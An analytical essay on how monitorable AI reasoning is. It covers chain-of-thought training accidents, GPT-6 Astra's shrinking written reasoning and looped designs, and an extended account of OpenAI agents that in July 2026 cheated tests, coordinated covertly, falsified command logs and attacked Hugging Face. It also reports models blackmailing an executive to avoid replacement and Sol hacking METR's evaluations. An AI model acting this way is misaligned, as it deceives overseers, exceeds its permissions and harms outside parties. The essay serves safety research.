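Even companies that meant to keep a model's reasoning out of the reward calculation have sometimes failed. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward calculation in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had already found a separate, much smaller error in the training of Opus 4.6. The reasoning of Claude Opus 4 had also been exposed, apparently because the company hadn't decided whether to prevent this.

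Redwood Research thought that checking 100 random inputs to the reward calculation would probably have exposed the larger error. At a rate of 8%, about eight of them would have contained reasoning that should not have been there. Redwood praised Anthropic for reporting the errors and noted that the company's risk assessments did not rely much on reading the reasoning.

OpenAI built software to search its past training runs for similar mistakes, and found that some of the models grading its agents' work had access to the agents' reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts. OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have done substantial damage. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected training.

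Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees. Its author estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the concern he would otherwise have had. The rest came from the scale of the training. OpenAI's tests could have missed an effect on 1% of the grades. If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, that would amount to

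10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

of training in which the reasoning changed the grade. Few experiments on how fast monitorability declines have used that much. The reviewer gave about a 3% chance that the model had learned not to mention harmful goals or similar things in its reasoning. OpenAI's monitorability score might not show such a change, and Guan and colleagues' experiment with three penalised topics suggests that this is a reasonable worry.

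Other parts of training may influence the reasoning more than these accidents do. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models put considerably less of their reasoning into text than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because Claude does not separate its reasoning sharply from its answers, so training on the answers also affects the reasoning. New models also learn partly from text that older models wrote, and could pick up their habits. If so, a company could prevent every such accident and its models' reasoning could still become harder to monitor.

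### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to interpret and monitor. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the measurements.

Most of the decline comes from Astra's reasoning being shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. When Astra does reason at length, the difference from Sol mostly disappears, but not on every test. In one exception, a patient's own diagnosis influenced Astra's answers, while its reasoning presented the conclusion as reached independently. Yet Astra's final answers in that test cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did, so an overseer who read only the reasoning would have missed information that the final answers gave the user.

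Astra can also do much more without any written reasoning. The system card cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which suggest that the tasks it can complete this way may have become about ten times longer, measured by how long they take people. This is a larger and more worrying change than a loss of habit, because it reduces the number of tasks for which the model needs to write down its reasoning. If a model has only stopped writing down thoughts that it could keep silent anyway, overseers can still count on seeing its hardest reasoning.

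Another test measures how well a model can control its own reasoning when a user asks it to, for instance by writing only in lower-case letters. OpenAI wants this ability to be weak, since a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it either. For reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Astra sometimes avoided detection when testers instructed it to, though OpenAI found no sign that it could hide the reasoning a task requires inside unrelated text.

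Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models, and OpenAI has not established why. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly reward the reasoning to any significant extent, and quite confident that changes in the network's design did not cause the new control. Astra also became better at working without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has not ruled out the design as a cause of that. It found that the two abilities increased together.

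The scaffold logs commands and outputs however little reasoning a model writes, and monitors that saw only these did better with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI expects very destructive actions to be recognisable from the commands alone, but is less hopeful about subtle misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing poor work on safety research, because bad work looks much the same whether or not the model intended it.

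OpenAI released Astra anyway, because in its tests the model respected safety restrictions more often than Sol did. In a simulation of over 54,000 programming tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often. Some of that improvement could be misbehaviour that the monitors no longer noticed, but they would have had to get much worse to explain all of it. OpenAI wrote that if later models declined by a similar amount, it would probably soon be much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It said it would not accept a decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that its models are well aligned.

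### Reasoning without words

Some researchers have designed networks that reason at length without writing. One attraction is that these networks can pass forward far more information than a written token, which conveys at most about 17 bits even with a vocabulary of 100,000. A vector (a list of numbers) inside the network might contain 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in total. Writing out one such vector exactly would take almost 4,000 tokens. A network doesn't use all of this capacity, and Roger thought that discarding most of the information at each token might even help a model reason. But a model that can pass the whole vector forward can either keep the information or discard it.

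Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", lets a model do some of its reasoning in vectors instead of words. Researchers at Meta and the University of California, San Diego, introduced it in December 2024. The model feeds the vector from its last layer back in as its next input, without choosing a token, and repeats this for several rounds before returning to words. The researchers trained it on written solutions, replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time. Unlike a written sentence, which usually commits the model to one next step, a vector can represent several at once.

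They tested this on GPT-2, a small model from 2019. With this method, the model solved about 34% of school maths problems, compared with 43% when it reasoned in writing and 17% when it answered without reasoning steps. The method needed about a third as many steps as written reasoning. On logic puzzles that require searching through possibilities, it scored 97%, compared with 78% for written reasoning.

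Recurrent-depth models, also known as looped transformers, send their vectors through the same group of layers several times before producing each token. If a 100-layer network runs 40 of its layers four times, each token follows 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 layers of computation instead of 100. Such a model can still write a chain of thought, but more of its reasoning can happen between one word and the next. In 2025 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-weight model of this kind, and it did better on reasoning tasks when it looped more times.

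Reusing layers makes a network of a given size more capable. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model …*, mentions studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. Those were research models, and it isn't clear how much of the savings would carry over to the largest systems. Kahn adds that companies have a commercial reason to hide reasoning, because rivals can't train their own models on text that a model never writes.

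Astra is the clearest case of a leading model with this design. The Information reported in early September that part of its network uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Korbak's co-authors, replied that the company cared deeply about monitoring and had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. He promised more details later. Astra still writes out reasoning, so it has not gone as far as Coconut.

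Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, pointed to an incident that July when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Reading the agents' reasoning was one of the few ways investigators could work out what had happened. Several of the experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might copy the method and take it further.

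### Training a model to show its reasoning

Other researchers are trying to get more of the reasoning back into text. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, add a stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the reasoning C reduces uncertainty about the output Y:

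I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty before reading, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Suppose the campsite agent is equally likely to choose any of four sites, so H(Y) is 2 bits. If its reasoning always lets a reader predict the choice, the mutual information is 2 bits. If the agent only ever writes "I will pick a suitable site", the mutual information is 0.

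The method does not grade thoughts as good or bad, so it gives a model no incentive to make them look innocent. This is the main difference from the penalty that Baker and colleagues tested. Anwar and colleagues tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less informative through training, and it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. It also helped monitors predict the unsafe behaviour of models whose reasoning was undamaged.

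The formula doesn't require English, so a private code would score just as well if it reliably predicted the output. The improvement for monitors suggests that the text in these experiments stayed readable, but it could become unreadable in a much longer training run. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a model as capable as Astra, or on one that has learned to do a task without written reasoning and gains nothing from adding it.

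Guan and colleagues found a simpler aid that needs no retraining. They asked a model follow-up questions about what it had done and gave the monitor the reasoning behind its answers, which improved monitorability substantially in many of their tests. This takes extra computing power, as does replacing a large model with a smaller one that writes more. Looped designs could save computing power, so a company that keeps its models' reasoning in text may have higher costs than its rivals. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, made a similar point in his reply to Pachocki. He wrote that others might go further even if OpenAI did not, and he urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide technical standard.

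## Whether a goal written in English is the goal the agent pursues

An agreement to keep models' reasoning in text would achieve only part of what Herd hoped for in 2023. He also argued that an agent with a goal in English is easier to align, because a person can write the goal, read it and change it. This can go wrong in three ways. The written goal may not match what its author meant. The model may understand the goal and still pursue something else. Or the agent may write down that it is pursuing something else, but people may not read the record in time.

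### What an instruction leaves out

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 18 unsolved problems with language models, lists the underspecification of goals in natural language among the risks of agents. An instruction fits many goals, and the person who wrote it would accept only some of them. The survey calls a system aligned when it is "trying" to behave as some person intends. An agent that does exactly what an instruction says may therefore not be aligned. An agent that tries to do what the person intends but fails for lack of skill still counts as aligned.

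The user of the campsite agent wrote: "Find three quiet campsites within two hours of Leeds. Save names and prices to a file." Two hours could be by car or by train. The price could be per tent or per person, in March or in August. A site may be quiet because few people go there or because it bans music after 10 p.m. People fill such gaps from experience, usually without noticing them, and a language model can do much the same. But if there are ten gaps and the agent guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, it will get all ten right in only about 60% of its runs (0.95¹⁰).

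Most of these mistakes are easy to fix, since a user who sees a price per person can ask for the price per tent. Failing to specify what the agent may do along the way can cause more harm. The instruction doesn't forbid opening accounts in the user's name or calling the owners at midnight to find out how noisy the site is. It also doesn't cover the case where only two quiet campsites exist. A sensible person would save two names and explain why, but an agent that treats "three" as a requirement has a reason to stretch the meaning of "quiet" or invent a third site.

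In May 2026, OpenAI accidentally gave agents impossible tasks. According to its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, one agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using linked documents but had no internet access to open them. It reasoned at length and tried to get around the block. Four days later, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on a shared server asking other agents for it: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" An office worker might do the same, and someone writing a task could easily fail to rule it out.

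More careful wording can help in some cases. METR believes that the exact wording of a task affects how often a model cheats at it. But better wording helps only if the model follows it.

### Agents that knew the rules

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test has more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

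METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test, or using a strategy the task disallows, instead of solving the task. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to mark it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

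The estimate of Sol's ability depends almost entirely on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose that in ten attempts at a long task a model succeeds honestly four times, cheats four times and fails twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if it counts as success, and 67% if METR leaves out the cheating attempts. The task is beyond the model's time horizon at the first rate and within it at the other two. When METR left out cheating attempts, it lost all its data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three time-horizon estimates robust, and the highest is far longer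 than any task in the test.

Sol's cheating is the reward hacking that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected written goals to prevent. They were right that a model can understand a task without a formula for success, but it can also understand how to get a good score without doing what the goal's author wants. Some of Sol's cheating may have come from unclear rules, since METR's definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs that no instruction mentioned. Unclear rules are less likely to explain its use of disallowed strategies.

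METR found it partly reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly and that OpenAI caught and reported several incidents, because this suggested OpenAI would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR would worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's lawyers and press office had to approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

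Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* had tested a sharper conflict in 2025. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers control of email accounts at simulated companies. In the best-known scenario, the model's instructions gave it a goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness. It then read emails showing that the company was changing direction, and that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

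Some of these models also resorted to blackmail when their replacement would have had the same goal, so the fault doesn't seem to lie only in an instruction that didn't say the goal should lapse when the company changed its mind. When the researchers added explicit instructions not to do such things, the models did them less often but by no means stopped. Several wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then went ahead, which shows that a model can understand a prohibition and still break it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways out, so the percentages don't predict how often agents blackmail anyone in ordinary use.

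Developers now treat this as a reason to hold back a product. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. According to Reuters' account of that report, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. That describes a failure to respect limits rather than to understand the task, but outsiders can't tell how clearly OpenAI had stated those limits without seeing the instructions it used.

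### What investigators learned from the July record

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is relevant to all three problems. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, from a target program by using one specified weakness. The instructions clearly prohibited other methods, and using one would fail the test.

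In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed what happened. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and a copy of an improvised message board the agents had used to talk to each other. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on Sol.

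Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets can't be exploited through the specified weakness. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without touching the target. They could have submitted these flags and earned a perfect score, but they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that an automatic scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had found the flags. Although OpenAI's version had no such scorer, the agents spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

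Without the written reasoning, the obvious guess would have been that they wanted to steal the answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Many had more than one:

| Motive in the written reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other attempts | 89 |
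| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The reasoning also shows that the agents had not misunderstood their instructions. They often wrote that their actions were outside the task, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of it. One agent acknowledged it had no permission to attack outside systems, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another refused to take part. A third avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines for ethical reasons but carried on with the attack. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. One that had found exposed login details decided that reporting them was not its task.

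The agents also pursued an aim that nobody had written down. They regularly shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some deliberately ended their own runs, or risked wrecking them, to give the others information. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to give up its chance, then concluded, "Sacrifice rational." Another noted that the task did not tell the agents to help each other. Someone who read only the instructions would have had no reason to expect the agents to do so. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, which probably explains some of this behavior.

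Messages between agents are in one way better evidence than private reasoning. An agent may not act on what it writes to itself, but when one agent posted a request and another carried it out, the text clearly affected what the second agent did. The investigators could trace requests to the actions that followed because nearly all communication passed through the board. For 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages, they found the exact action that had posted the message.

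### What the record could not settle

The transcripts were often many millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million, 1,300 of them would contain about two billion words. One person reading full-time at 250 words a minute would need roughly 65 years to finish them. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices. They used about $400,000 of computing to have Sol read the transcripts for them, and checked what they could by hand.

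Sol was therefore reporting on an incident in which other copies of Sol had taken part. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. Herd and Cotton-Barratt had both expected AI systems to do most of the reading. Using Sol for this in July made the investigation possible, but it also made the conclusions less certain.

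The record was hard to understand even though it was in English. The agents wrote to each other in strings of capitals and abbreviations that other agents understood immediately but the investigators couldn't follow without a lot of context. Some passages of reasoning remained unclear after close study. The agents had also encoded thousands of files in the board's entries, and the investigators opened only a small share of those they managed to decode.

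The log of the agents' commands is normally a useful check on their written reasoning, but it was not fully reliable either. Some agents learned to make it show a command or result that differed from the real one. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain such falsified entries. All the entries Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, and more skilful falsifications would have been harder to spot.

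The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. They suggest that the agents may have learned to act as if no one would grade their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. If so, that policy helped keep the most informative part of the record honest. But this is a guess, and the agents may instead have picked up the idea from the ExploitGym paper.

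The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Transcripts alone could not have shown how the behaviour arose, because an agent can write that it wants to help its peers without knowing which rewards made it that way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal for studies that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. Such studies could take weeks or months and would need deep access to a company's systems.

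Outsiders also depend on what OpenAI lets them see. For commercial reasons, it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts of reasoning, so they had to paraphrase the rest. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes OpenAI's own report for containing essentially no verbatim extracts.

### When people noticed

The agents wrote openly to each other for weeks before anyone at OpenAI understood how much this mattered. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

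| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Used an earlier message board and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed both |
| 27 June | Used the board during a run of ExploitGym | Responded to a security alert and found the board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the server that held the board | Discovered that agents had taken control of the server and replaced it |
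| 7–8 July | Set up a new board | Restarted the security tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | Did not detect it |
| 19–20 July | Gained further access to OpenAI's own systems | Responded to another security alert, connected it with Hugging Face and stopped the tests |

Nearly eight weeks passed between the first observation and the decision to stop. Hugging Face acted faster, shutting the agents out by 13 July and announcing the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

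The decisive alert came from a tool that watches for unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. Hundreds of agents were discussing the attack in words, but nobody had been reading their reasoning closely enough to stop them. Staff did see some earlier signs, including a message board they knew about in May and again in June, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not grasp the board's significance in early July. Stopping the agents required someone to read the text, recognise what it meant and have the authority to act.

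This weakens the reassurance METR offered in its assessment of Sol. METR published the assessment on 26 June, the day agents in one of OpenAI's tests first took control of the internal server. OpenAI discovered that nine days later. But METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of models that its own staff use for their work, and the July agents were running in a test environment with fewer safeguards.

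OpenAI has since said that its current monitor for written reasoning would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, given how explicit the reasoning was, but a monitor is easier to build or judge once everyone knows what it should have found. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company now examines agents' reasoning much more closely, along with their tools and actions. CyberScoop reports that staff are to receive an alert within 30 minutes of a problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. These measures address the delay, but they rely on future agents writing as openly as these did, and Astra already writes down less of its reasoning.

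### The reply that these agents learned from results

The people who favoured language-model agents in 2023 can fairly reply to much of this that they had warned against building agents this way. Herd's case assumed no further reinforcement learning, and Cotton-Barratt opposed training models for success at large tasks. OpenAI's research model met neither condition. Its training rewarded persistence, and some of it happened while the first message board and the unintended internet access were available. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their own environment.

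An agent that has earned rewards by getting around obstacles will probably treat the next restriction as another obstacle, regardless of its prompt. On this view, the events of July confirmed the warnings of 2023 but are little evidence about an agent like Auto-GPT, whose model had not been trained on whole tasks. The agents' behaviour fits this explanation well, because they kept pursuing the part of the task that a score could measure and dropped the part about how to achieve it.

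The explanation is still only probable, because nobody has published an experiment that removes those rewards and shows that the behaviour disappears. GPT-4.1, which was not one of OpenAI's reasoning models, also attempted blackmail in Anthropic's simulations, which suggests that training for persistence isn't the only cause. The reply also defends a design that the leading companies have largely abandoned. It supports the claim that agents built as Herd and Cotton-Barratt advised would have been safer, but not the prediction that keeping goals in English would make the agents people built safe.

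### Following instructions, and whose

Herd's later argument depends less on people reading an agent's thoughts than on the model's training to follow instructions. An agent that wants a particular result has a reason to resist anyone who changes its orders, because the change threatens that result, but an agent that wants to do what it is told can follow the new orders and still get what it wants. Herd thought this avoided many of the worst problems in alignment.

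Some evidence supports him. After the incident, OpenAI tested unreleased models with the scaffold and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. It found that their tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x", according to CyberScoop. If that result holds up, ordinary text and code around a model can change its behaviour a great deal. The test changed the scaffold and the instructions together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, and "can" suggests that the reduction was not always so large.

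A hundredfold reduction may also be too small for the numbers involved. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that July. If there were 30,000 and 1% of them would break the rules in this way, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of rule-breakers from 300 to three. In July one agent started the main message board, and others soon joined it. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them took part.

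Those agents were also, in a sense, following instructions. They accepted assignments from one another, waited when another agent called a halt, and gave up their own chances of success when a coordinator asked them to. One asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, and obeyed when another agent vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person. Obedience did some good in that case, but more often it drew agents further into a project that the people running the test had never authorised.

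Herd's argument therefore needs an agent that can identify whose instructions to follow. A language model receives text from the developer, the user, web pages and other agents in the same prompt. Anwar and colleagues' 2024 survey lists the lack of robust privilege levels within that text as another unsolved problem. Developers do train models to give some sources priority, but the July agents still followed a message board over clear instructions from the people running the test.
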